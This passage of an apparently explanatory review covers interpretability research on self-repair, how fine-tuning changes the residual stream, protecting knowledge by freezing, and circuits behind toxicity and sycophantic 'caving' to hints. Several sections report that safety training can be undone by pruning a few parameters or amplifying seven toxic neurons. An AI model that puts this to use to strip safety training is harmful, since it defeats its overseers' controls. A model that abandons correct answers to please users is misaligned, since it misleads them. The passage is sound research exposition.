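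Because of self-repair, a component may be important even if ablating it changes little, contrary to a common inference. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair is complete, ablating it gives the same result as ablating a head that does nothing. Rushing and Nanda point out that even the question of whether such a head is important becomes unclear, since it may be irrelevant or it may be important and well backed up.

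Some researchers are less worried about experiments that only identify which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and partial repair will seldom push their measured effects below the threshold for inclusion. The risk of missing a component is greater when its effect is borderline or when repair is nearly complete.

Ablating a component can also cause little loss when no other component changes its behavior in response. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six often changed the prediction, for example from "essential" to "crucial" after "Diagnostic services play an". On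 average, removing all six changed the probability of the model's original first choice by 0.42.

Shilov and colleagues then kept these six neurons, along with four that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removed the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. The average change was only 0.08. They compare the six neurons to votes. If five votes are enough, the sixth can be removed without any of the others changing. This is ordinary redundancy, which the self-repair formula would detect only if a later component's output changed.

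An experimenter can separate these cases by measuring more than one effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests repair. The experimenter can then freeze later components at their normal outputs to measure how much the repair contributed, and ablate suspected backups together with the original component to see what the model can do without them. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the stream's norm the most, and suggest freezing the normalization factor during the test.

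### Why self-repair might exist

Ordinary training never ablates a head, so it doesn't directly train a model to compensate for a missing one. Some self-repair is clearly a side effect, because the final normalization would enlarge the remaining signal after an ablation in any model that uses it, whatever the model has learned.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation for backup heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that each layer updates a draft of the final prediction in the residual stream, reducing the remaining error. Under this hypothesis, several heads can perform the same task, and when an early head performs it, that head also signals to later heads that the task no longer needs doing. If a researcher ablates the early head, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task.

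Some evidence supports this. On ordinary text, the backup name-movers sometimes move names without any ablation. They also begin to do so on the IOI task when researchers give them the stream that the name-movers normally receive. In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda added one head's output to its own input, and the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. This is consistent with the output signalling that the task is done.

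But the hypothesis can't explain every case. Rushing and Nanda found no sign of repair for heads that attend to the previous token, or for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They suggest that such basic tasks may have dedicated heads, and that other tasks may take too many steps for later layers to repeat. The results on model size are also hard to reconcile with a general version of the hypothesis. Larger models usually have more layers in which to correct an error, yet the larger Pythia models made up for less of the damage.

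Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation for release. They used the logit lens to read the margin between the two names after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the margin rose above its final value and then fell, which they call an overshoot. In the two largest, it peaked at the output. They suggest that smaller models learn copy suppression to correct the overshoot, which would explain why they have more suppression to release. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 25 per cent of the margin in the smallest model and 5 per cent in the largest.

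In checkpoints saved during training, the overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, which fits this account but doesn't show that one caused the other. The overshoot also depends on what the right name is compared with. When Gupta and colleagues compared it with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name, the average margin peaked at the last layer in all six models.

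## How fine-tuning changes what flows through the residual stream

Fine-tuning usually changes the outputs of many layers at once, each by a small amount, whereas ablation removes one component's output. In a fine-tuned model, every layer after the first changed one receives a different residual stream, even if its own weights haven't changed.

### Splitting each layer's output

Because every layer adds to the stream, one can separate what the base layer would have added from what fine-tuning changed. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the state x(l) that enters each layer. They then feed the same state to the matching layer of the base model. Whatever the base layer adds is the pretraining component, PTC. The fine-tuned layer's output minus PTC is the fine-tuning component, FTC. The update becomes

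x(l+1) = x(l) + PTC(l) + FTC(l)

and over all L layers

x(L) = x(0) + Σ PTC(l) + Σ FTC(l)

The split is exact for every method of fine-tuning, and computing it takes about as long as two forward passes.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the state entering a layer is (4, 0). The base layer adds (1, 2), and the fine-tuned layer adds (1, −1). PTC is then (1, 2) and FTC is (0, −3), and the new state is (5, −1) instead of (5, 2). Fine-tuning changes only the second coordinate. Suppose also that a neuron in the next layer has an activation equal to the positive part of that coordinate. Its activation on this input falls from 2 to 0, even though fine-tuning has not changed its weights. An input that raised the second coordinate by 3 would bring the activation back to 2. Researchers have described a similar effect when DPO makes a model write less toxic text.

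After normalization, the first coordinate of the next layer's input rises from 0.93 to 0.98 because (5, −1) is shorter than (5, 2).

PTC measures what a base layer would add to the fine-tuned model's state, which can differ from what it adds in the base model on the same text. Suppose the silenced neuron is in a second layer that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, and it writes its activation to the first coordinate. In the base model, this layer turns (5, 2) into (7, 2). In the fine-tuned model, it receives (5, −1) and adds nothing. Its FTC is zero because the two versions of the layer are identical, and its PTC is zero because the base layer would also add nothing to (5, −1). The final states of the two models differ by (−2, −3), but the FTCs add up to only (0, −3). The remaining −2 in the first coordinate comes from a pretrained layer's response to an earlier change. Late fine-tuned layers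 can come to depend on earlier changes in the same way.

### A bound and a ratio

Nuti and colleagues use the split to limit how far the two models' final states can drift apart. At each depth they compare the accumulated components:

β(l) = ‖Σ FTC‖ / (‖Σ PTC‖ + ‖Σ FTC‖)

The sums run over the layers before depth l, and ‖·‖ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. Let β be the highest value this ratio reaches at any depth. Let M be the largest output a base layer can produce, and let B limit how much a base layer's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Then

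‖x_tuned(L) − x_base(L)‖ ≤ L · M · (1 + B)^L · β / (1 − β)

If the fine-tuning components stay small relative to the pretraining components, the final states must be similar. The factor (1 + B)^L accounts for base layers that respond to earlier changes, as the second layer did in the example, but it also makes the bound very loose. For 32 layers, the factor is about 21 when B is 0.1 and more than 4 billion when B is 1. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to measure the ratio than as a prediction of how much two real models differ.

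In practice, Nuti and colleagues use the ratio after the last layer, at the last token only, which they call the Tuning Contribution. They choose the last token because its state determines the next prediction. They use the final ratio instead of the highest one because the highest depends too much on the order of the layers' updates. If the first layer's update came entirely from fine-tuning, β would be 1 and the bound would be infinite, even if pretraining contributed just as much in later layers.

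In the worked example, the absolute values in each component sum to 3, so the Tuning Contribution is 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5. If Euclidean length were used instead, it would be 3/(√5 + 3), or about 0.57.

A high ratio doesn't imply that the two models give different answers, as a corrected version of an example from the same paper shows. The starting state is zero. The base model's first layer adds h and its second adds a copy of whatever it receives, so the final state is 2h. The fine-tuned model's first layer adds 2h and its second adds nothing, so its final state is also 2h. But the pretraining components are h and 2h, which total 3h, and the fine-tuning components are h and −2h, which total −h. This gives a Tuning Contribution of 0.25, even though the two final states are identical.

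Nuti and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2 7B. They gave it harmless questions beginning "Could you tell me", each answered "No", then a last question about rain. As they added examples, the difference between the two models' final states at first shrank relative to the base model's state, while the Tuning Contribution rose. They suggest that the examples of refusal activated more of what fine-tuning had added, although the model's answer had stopped changing.

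The ratio can also miss changes because it measures only the sum of the components. If fine-tuning makes layer 5 add h and layer 8 add −h, the two cancel in the sum, but layers 6 and 7 still receive a changed stream, and some of their neurons may stop activating.

### Turning the fine-tuning component up and down

To check that FTC has something to do with behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α at every layer:

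x(l+1) = x(l) + PTC(l) + α · FTC(l)

Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. They tried seven values between 0.75 and 1.25 in nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each task, they chose the α that scored highest on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, so the gains don't come from fitting α to the test questions.

On the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, they report statistically significant gains on 71 per cent of tasks, with average improvements of 1.03 to 2.69 per cent. Humanities and social science subjects tended to gain more than the sciences. The detailed results show almost no gain for Gemma 7B and Vicuna 13B. The gains show that the strength fixed by training was seldom the best one for a given subject, but they don't show whether fine-tuning had gone too far or not far enough, since the best α could be above or below 1.

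Stated beliefs changed more. The researchers used 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions on topics such as politics, religion and personality. Choosing α to raise agreement with a view increased average agreement by 1.5 to 5.2 points, depending on the model, and choosing it to lower agreement reduced the average by 2.3 to 13.3 points. (The paper's text gives a maximum fall of 25.2, which doesn't match its detailed results.) In Llama 2 13B, a 25 per cent increase in FTC raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent.

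This experiment is not enough to support Nuti and colleagues' conclusion that the fine-tuning data strongly represented Christian beliefs. The same procedure raised Vicuna 7B's agreement with psychopathic statements by 31.6 points, and few people would infer that its developers had trained it on psychopathy. Changing the strength of FTC at every layer also moves the residual stream away from states that arose in training, which alone may change some answers.

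The written answers changed less. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B whether it would say that a country must have strict immigration policies. With α at 0.75, the answer began "I'm just an AI". At 1 and 1.25, it began "As a responsible and ethical assistant".

The Tuning Contribution also depends on the kind of text. Nuti and colleagues compared 97-token passages from web pages with conversations from a dataset built to train helpful and harmless assistants. The chance that a random conversation had a higher Tuning Contribution than a random web passage was between 0.89 and 1.00 in eight of the nine models, and 0.63 in the ninth, a version of Gemma called Zephyr. Fine-tuning therefore has less effect on the stream when the text resembles pretraining data. However, the layout of the conversations may account for part of the difference, because the test can't separate layout from content.

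### What the split leaves open

The identity holds for any two models of the same shape, because a layer's output f(x) equals g(x) + [f(x) − g(x)] for any function g. The two components would still add up exactly if a randomly initialized network replaced the base model. The identity therefore doesn't show that PTC is the part of the base model that survived.

Suppose fine-tuning had made the first layer in the worked example add (0, 0). PTC would still be (1, 2), because the calculation uses the base model's weights. FTC would be (−1, −2), and the ratio would still be 0.5. The layer would no longer write the pretrained value to the first coordinate, as it did in the original example, but the split would still attribute half of the total to pretraining.

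Nuti and colleagues prove that if the fine-tuned model consists of the base model's circuits plus some new ones, then PTC is the combined output of the old circuits and FTC is the combined output of the new ones. Whether fine-tuning works by adding circuits is a separate empirical question. To answer it, an experimenter has to intervene on a pretrained mechanism inside the fine-tuned model and see whether the output depends on it.

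### Frozen neurons with changing inputs

The silenced neuron shows how a change in one layer can disable an unchanged neuron in another. Aguilar (2026) explains in *What Should We Freeze?* that freezing part of a model may not be enough to protect what it has learned, because training can still change the earlier outputs that reach the frozen neurons through the residual stream.

Aguilar tested the effect of these paths in VGG-8, a small image classifier in which an experimenter can cut them. The network first learned to classify photographs of objects, then to read digits in photographs of house numbers. In each run, Aguilar froze 40 or 70 per cent of the neurons, chosen either at random or by a score of how much each contributed to the next layer. The score is the size of a neuron's output weights times its typical activation, relative to the total for the layer.

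In half of the runs, Aguilar also cut every connection from a trainable neuron into a frozen one. Connections in the other direction stayed, so the trainable neurons could still use the frozen features. The table gives accuracy on the old task, averaged over 20 runs. Each run used 20 of the old classes, so guessing would score 5 per cent.

| Frozen neurons | Incoming paths cut | Incoming paths open |
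|---|---|---|
| 40%, chosen by score | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| 40%, chosen at random | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 70%, chosen by score | 57.3% | 5.6% |
| 70%, chosen at random | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Accuracy on the new task was between 81 and 82 per cent in every case. Freezing the same 70 per cent of neurons, chosen by score, preserved most of the old ability when the trainable neurons could not change the frozen neurons' inputs, and almost none of it when they could.

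Cutting the paths from the trainable part of the network to the frozen neurons helped little when those neurons were chosen at random. One likely reason is that the cut also removes the inputs those neurons used to receive from the trainable part. A frozen set has to contain enough of the original computation to work without the trainable part.

The learning rate matters as well. When Aguilar trained the whole network at a twentieth of the rate and froze nothing, the network kept 32.6 per cent accuracy on the old task and learned the new one equally well. The lower rate therefore preserved more accuracy on the old task than freezing 70 per cent of the neurons while letting faster training change their inputs.

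### Protecting a transformer

An experimenter can't isolate neurons this way in an ordinary transformer, because frozen and trainable neurons share the residual stream. Aguilar's alternative, Guarded Freezing, freezes all the attention weights and then the MLP weights whose updates would disturb the model most.

The second step uses a score called drift-value. If training changes the weight between input j and neuron i by δ, the neuron's input changes by δ times x_j. How far this spreads depends on r_i, the strength with which the change passes on to the block's output. The score is

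drift-value = r_i² × average of x_j²

If r_i is 2, a weight whose input is typically 3 scores 36, and one whose input is typically 0.5 scores 1. The formula doesn't include the weight's own size. Drift-value measures how much harm an update could do, not how much knowledge the weight holds.

Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to the model Qwen3-1.7B, then retested it on three multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag and two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ. The table gives the lowest of the three accuracies, averaged over nine runs. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

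| Frozen during training | Worst-task accuracy | Share of new facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and 35.2% of MLP weights, at random | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and 35.2% of MLP weights, by drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |

Full fine-tuning reduced the worst score almost to chance. Freezing attention and the selected MLP weights prevented about three-quarters of that loss without making the new facts harder to learn. Selecting weights by an older score based on squared gradients worked about as well, at 0.511, so the result doesn't depend on using drift-value. Selecting by drift-value also gave higher average scores than selecting at random in all six models in the main comparison, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

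These conditions were deliberately harsh, since the model saw the same few facts for 40 passes at a learning rate chosen to cause forgetting. At half that rate, full fine-tuning left Qwen3-1.7B at 0.405. The benchmarks measure only what the model answers, so a score near chance may mean that the old knowledge is gone, or that later layers can no longer use it because the residual stream has changed.

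Aguilar also measured where the changes came from in runs that froze a set of MLP neurons and trained the rest of the model. Attention outputs accounted for 49 per cent of the change in the frozen neurons' inputs, trainable MLP neurons for 27 per cent, and other frozen neurons for 24 per cent. The frozen neurons contributed because changes in their inputs changed their outputs, even though their weights were fixed.

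This chain helps explain why freezing attention reduced the loss of accuracy more than a simple calculation predicts. If everything else had stayed the same, removing attention's contribution would have reduced the squared input change by 43 per cent. Freezing attention actually reduced the loss of accuracy by 57 or 68 per cent, depending on how the computer rounded numbers. The comparison is rough because accuracy needn't fall in proportion to the input change, but the larger reduction is what one would expect if less change in attention also meant less change in the MLPs.

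A model can lose old abilities even when every pretrained weight is frozen, if new parts write to the same residual stream. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 0.642 to 0.572 after training with LoRA, which leaves the original matrices frozen. The drop was larger in DINOv3, a vision transformer that Aguilar trained to recognize three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 0.728 to 0.373 with bottleneck adapters, which are small trainable modules placed after each MLP block. When Aguilar froze the original network and widened each MLP with new neurons, accuracy stayed at 0.725. So whether old abilities survived depended on what the new parts wrote to the stream when the model received the old kind of input.

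### Weights that rounding leaves unchanged

The 35.2 per cent figure comes from a rounding effect that can distort comparisons of weights before and after fine-tuning. Developers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with few digits of precision. Near 0.04, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so ordinary rounding discards an update of 0.0001. Aguilar estimated that, at the learning rate used here, typical updates would fail to change 35.2 per cent of the MLP weights in Qwen3-1.7B. To keep this effect out of the comparison, Aguilar ran the main experiments on this model with a form of random rounding that preserves small updates on average.

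Ordinary rounding protects the largest weights. When Aguilar deliberately froze these weights, the model did not retain clearly higher accuracy than when the same number of randomly chosen weights were frozen, which suggests that the largest weights are not necessarily the most important. An exact match between many base and fine-tuned weights may therefore reflect the number format more than any tendency of training to preserve important features.

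### Feature distortion in earlier work

Research on image classifiers had already shown that changing one part of a network can make it incompatible with another part. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new final layer, called the head. Full fine-tuning trains both.

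Across ten tests, fine-tuning averaged 85 per cent accuracy on images like the training data, compared with 83 per cent for linear probing. On images from a different distribution, such as sketches instead of photographs, fine-tuning averaged 59 per cent and linear probing 66 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues explain the reversal with a two-layer linear model, f(x) = v·Bx, in which B computes the features and v is the head. The gradient for B is a combination of the training inputs, so training never changes how B responds to an input direction orthogonal to all of them. The features change for inputs like the training data and stay the same for others, but the same head has to work with both. They call this feature distortion.

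Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained network computes one feature, x₁ + x₂. All the training examples have x₂ = 0. Linear probing sets the head to 2, which gives the right answer everywhere. Full fine-tuning, if the head starts at 1, raises the head and the feature's first weight together until their product is 2, so each ends at √2, about 1.41. The second weight stays at 1. The model's answer is then 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is correct on the training data, but its x₂ coefficient is 29 per cent too small.

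If the head had started at 2, the model would have made no errors on the training data, and the features wouldn't have changed. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In their tests, this method scored 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points higher on unfamiliar data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. The advantage of a frozen network depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between the familiar and unfamiliar data. If the features are weaker or the two kinds of data are very similar, full fine-tuning could be better on both.

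*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that probing first only delays the distortion. In the nonlinear networks it analyses, probing doesn't find the best head even with unlimited data, so both the head and the features shift once full training begins. In its experiments, the resulting distortion was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The paper instead studies giving the inner layers a lower learning rate throughout training.

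How much fine-tuning harms a pretrained model also varies. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared fine-tuning with a frozen probe in models of brain recordings, and fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points across all 24, but improved CBraMod's in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, which is plausible but unconfirmed because it tested none of the remedies.

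Kumar and colleagues' account applies only partly to language models. Developers usually keep the pretrained unembedding when they fine-tune one, so there is no untrained head to set off the distortion. The rule about gradients still holds for each weight matrix under plain gradient descent, since an update can change the matrix's response only to inputs that overlap with the training inputs. But common optimizers rescale each weight's update separately, which breaks the rule. Inputs to a transformer's layers also share many directions, so training on one kind of text can change the features of another.

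## When fine-tuning covers, bypasses or reuses a pretrained mechanism

When a fine-tuned model answers differently from its base model, the mechanism behind the old answer may still be there. Fine-tuning can cover the mechanism by changing what later layers do with its output. It can bypass the mechanism by changing the residual stream so that the mechanism no longer activates, as happened to the silenced neuron in the two-dimensional example. It can also reuse the mechanism by making the model rely on it more heavily or in new situations. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists all three among the reported effects. Each idea goes back to a study from 2023 or 2024, and later tests have changed how these effects are understood, especially bypassing.

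### Covering: a wrapper around a counter

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built models with known abilities to make it easier to see what fine-tuning does to them. They made some with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from a formal grammar. Pretraining taught the second group to count or locate letters in a string. For some of these models, the letter to count was "a" in 99.9 per cent of the counting examples, while for others it was "a" in half of them and "b" in 30 per cent.

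The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count only "b", using data in which some or all of the strings, depending on the run, had exactly one more "b" than "a". A model that already counts "a" can exploit this shortcut by adding 1 to its old count. If f(x) is the old count, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. For a string with six "a"s, the wrapped counter gives 7, which is right if the string has seven "b"s but wrong if it has two.

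Models that had almost never counted "b" in pretraining did well only on test strings that contained the shortcut. Models that had counted "b" more often learned to count it properly, as long as the shortcut failed in some of the training strings.

The researchers searched for the wrapper by finding the neurons whose removal most improved the fine-tuned model's performance on the old task. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and reduced its accuracy at counting "b". The search used the old task's answers, so it was bound to favour neurons that interfered with that task. But removing 15 neurons could hardly create a counter from nothing, so most of the old mechanism must have been intact.

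A linear probe on the residual stream after each block could also usually recover the count of "a", at about the same depths as in the pretrained model. Jain and colleagues define a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right result. The pruning result is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model's own later layers could still turn the old count into an answer.

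They also trained the fine-tuned models to count "a" again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had practised both letters in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had hardly seen "b", the ones with wrappers, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining and had never been fine-tuned away from "a" needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Recovery was faster than this in every case, but the abstract's phrase "a few gradient steps" understates how long the models with wrappers took.

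### How far the counting result carries

The same researchers repeated the test on small language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Pretraining had taught these models to include features such as a plot twist on request. The researchers then trained them not to write twists, using three methods based on filtering such stories out of the data, and finally trained them to write twists again. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist, as judged by a classifier based on GPT-3.5, for the models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

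| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomization | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Filtering alone left twists in 44 per cent of stories, so those models had never lost the ability. The fairest comparison is between the second and last rows, since both models start at 12 per cent. After 30 steps, the model that had once learned to write twists produced them in 56 per cent of stories, compared with 31 per cent for the model that had never learned. Almost all the paper's figures for this test are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may be based on only 16 stories. If so, the difference is nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models,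 it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

Two later results are what one would expect if safety training also adds only a small, removable wrapper. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which pruning a selected 3 per cent of a model's parameters undid its safety training, and another in which safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer.

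The counting experiments show that a model can completely lose an ability in its answers while the mechanism inside it stays almost intact. They don't show how common wrappers are in large models. The clearest wrappers appeared when the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut built around the old ability, the model had little experience of the new task, and the learning rate was low. Ordinary instruction data may contain shortcuts too, but nobody has put them there on purpose, and several stages of training may change much more of the model's computation than the equivalent of 15 neurons.

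### Bypassing: toxic vectors that stay in place

A wrapper acts on the output of the old mechanism. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes that preference training can instead keep the old mechanism from activating. The paper studies how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, write less toxic text.

They first looked for the weights that produce toxicity:

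1. They trained a linear probe on the final residual stream to separate toxic from harmless comments, using about 560,000 labelled examples. It was right 94 per cent of the time.
2. They compared the probe's direction with the output vector of every MLP neuron, which they call a value vector, and kept the 128 closest matches.
3. They multiplied these vectors by the unembedding to see which tokens each one promotes. Many of the top tokens were insults and obscenities.

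These vectors and the probe's direction affect what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting a single layer-19 vector from the final stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

DPO lowered the score to 0.208. For training data, the researchers paired GPT-2's ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones, produced by steering the model towards the probe's direction. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. That still allows a vector to change at right angles to its original direction by up to 14 per cent of its length, but the average difference in norm was below 0.00001 everywhere except in the unembedding.

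DPO changed how active the toxic neurons were. A neuron activates when its input weights, k, have a positive dot product with the residual stream, x, so each neuron has a region of states that activate it. After DPO, the stream at layer 19 had shifted in a consistent direction, which moved many states out of the region of a highly toxic neuron. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO learns an offset that lets the stream bypass these regions.

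The offset originates in the layers before 19, yet most value vectors there had moved in the opposite direction to the stream. This happens because GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLPs, gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero, which reverses the direction of the shift. Suppose 20,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.05, and DPO moves each one's value vector by 0.001 against some direction d. Each neuron then adds −0.05 × −0.001 = 0.00005 along d. Together they move the stream by 1, although no single vector has changed noticeably.

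To check that the ability was still there, the researchers multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by 10. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and perplexity hardly changed. They interpret this as enlarging the regions that activate the neurons. By their formula, though, the regions stay the same, because multiplying the input weights k by 10 doesn't change the sign of k·x. The formula leaves out each neuron's bias, which could move the boundary. The clearest effect of the change is that these neurons respond about ten times as strongly whenever they are active. So the experiment shows that the toxic vectors can still produce toxic text when their neurons are activated strongly enough, but it doesn't show that DPO works by keeping the residual stream out of the regions that activate them.

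### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, tested the second claim directly. In the base model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so GPT-2's starting score is higher.

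| Model | Base model | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Even in the model where the idea arose, the neurons accounted for only a quarter of the reduction. Under a stricter definition, which counts only neurons that visibly promote toxic words, they accounted for even less.

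In their alternative account, DPO slightly changed nearly all MLP neurons. Between 52 and 58 per cent came to write less along the toxic direction, and the rest came to write more. The reduction in toxicity is the small difference between the total decrease and the total increase, both of which are large.

The neurons whose contribution to toxicity drops after DPO form four groups, defined by whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation is positive or negative. For example, a neuron that points away from toxicity but has a negative activation adds a little toxicity, and it adds less as its activation moves closer to zero. When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups into the base models together, they reproduced 121 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 85 per cent in Llama, 94 per cent in Gemma and 117 per cent in Mistral. The figure can exceed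 100 per cent because the patch leaves out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity rises.

This result is less informative than it looks, because the four groups together contain every neuron whose toxic output fell, so patching them is bound to move the stream away from the toxic direction. Yang and colleagues ran a better test of the account without using the DPO model. They took the 55 per cent of neurons most aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1 per cent, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as far as under DPO in all four models. The drawback was that the edited model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the originals. Still, the test confirms that very small shifts can have a large effect if enough neurons move together.

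Much of the original account still holds. In all four models, the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99, the change was spread over the whole network, and the toxic vectors stayed in place. Quieting the toxic neurons contributes to the effect, but the original account was wrong that it is the main cause. Most of the effect seems to come from a slight change in the balance of what all the neurons write, so "bypass" describes only a fraction of it.

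That fraction is uncertain because self-repair in the base model may have hidden part of the patch's effect, and nobody ran the opposite patch, which would restore the toxic neurons' old activations in the DPO model. The account also relies on a single toxic direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another, and the four groups were no longer clearly defined.

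Both teams think DPO spreads its changes thinly because it penalizes the model for moving far from its reference version. Lee and colleagues suggest that the lack of such a penalty in Jain and colleagues' experiment could explain why the changes there were concentrated in a few neurons. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in model, task and data, and neither team trained the same model with and without the penalty.

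### Reusing: the same circuit for tracking entities

Fine-tuning can also improve abilities that nobody set out to train. For example, models fine-tuned on arithmetic get better at entity tracking, which means keeping track of the things a text describes, such as which box holds which object. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-7B with versions fine-tuned on mathematics, including Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, to test whether the fine-tuned models had acquired a new way to track entities.

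They first found the circuit, the set of components that carries out the task, in the base model. Then they ran only those components with the weights from the fine-tuned models, and this circuit alone did better than the entire base model. New components can't easily explain the improvement, since the test left them out.

The components also kept their functions. Prakash and colleagues identified these functions with DCM, a method that automatically searches for the components responsible for a particular kind of information. In both the base and fine-tuned models, the circuit worked by tracking the position of the correct entity in the text. The researchers then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model, one part of the circuit at a time, to see which parts improved its performance. Most of the improvement came from better handling of the position information.

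The paper's phrase "primarily the same circuit" leaves room for some change elsewhere. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out that OLMo-2-1B, a small model with 272 heads and MLPs, loses substantial accuracy when a handful of them are removed at random. In such a model, damage from ablating a shared circuit is weak evidence that both versions of the model depend on that circuit in particular, unless ablating the same number of random components does much less damage.

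### Reusing: a circuit for following hints

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) made that comparison and followed a mechanism through several stages of training. The study examines prompts that hint at a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Models often abandon a right answer after such a hint, which the researchers call caving. Many people blame this on preference training, because human raters tend to like agreement.

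The researchers added four kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions: a suggestion from the user, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example with a wrong label. They reset each attention head's output to its value without the hint and counted how many answers became correct again. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting the eight most effective heads together reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the changed answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In two models, the researchers also chose the heads without using one kind of hint, and those heads still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the changes that hint caused. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

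Several experiments suggest that pretraining built this circuit. The most direct experiment copied the base model's weights for these heads into Tulu-3-8B, an open chat model made from Llama-3.1-8B. If fine-tuning had taught the heads to follow hints, the base weights should have reduced caving. The caving rate was 0.80 before the copy and 0.81 to 0.82 after it. The test covered only some of the heads' weights, and the copied heads still received the fine-tuned model's residual stream, so it shows only that the difference between the models isn't in those weights.

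Base models also often abandoned correct answers under pressure when the questions were in plain text. This didn't show up in earlier comparisons because they used the chat format, in which most base models rarely answer correctly and so have few correct answers to abandon. In chat format, fine-tuning seemed to make four of six models abandon correct answers more often. With plain text for both the base and fine-tuned versions, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

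LoRA training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, was enough to make the Llama base model choose the hinted answer on 86 to 94 per cent of the test questions in chat format. The Tulu model trained on 939,000 examples did so on 80 per cent. Resetting the same eight heads undid 54 to 73 per cent of the changed answers. The lightly trained models also got fewer questions right without a hint, 48 to 54 per cent against 73 per cent, so they may have chosen some hinted answers because they could not answer the question correctly anyway.

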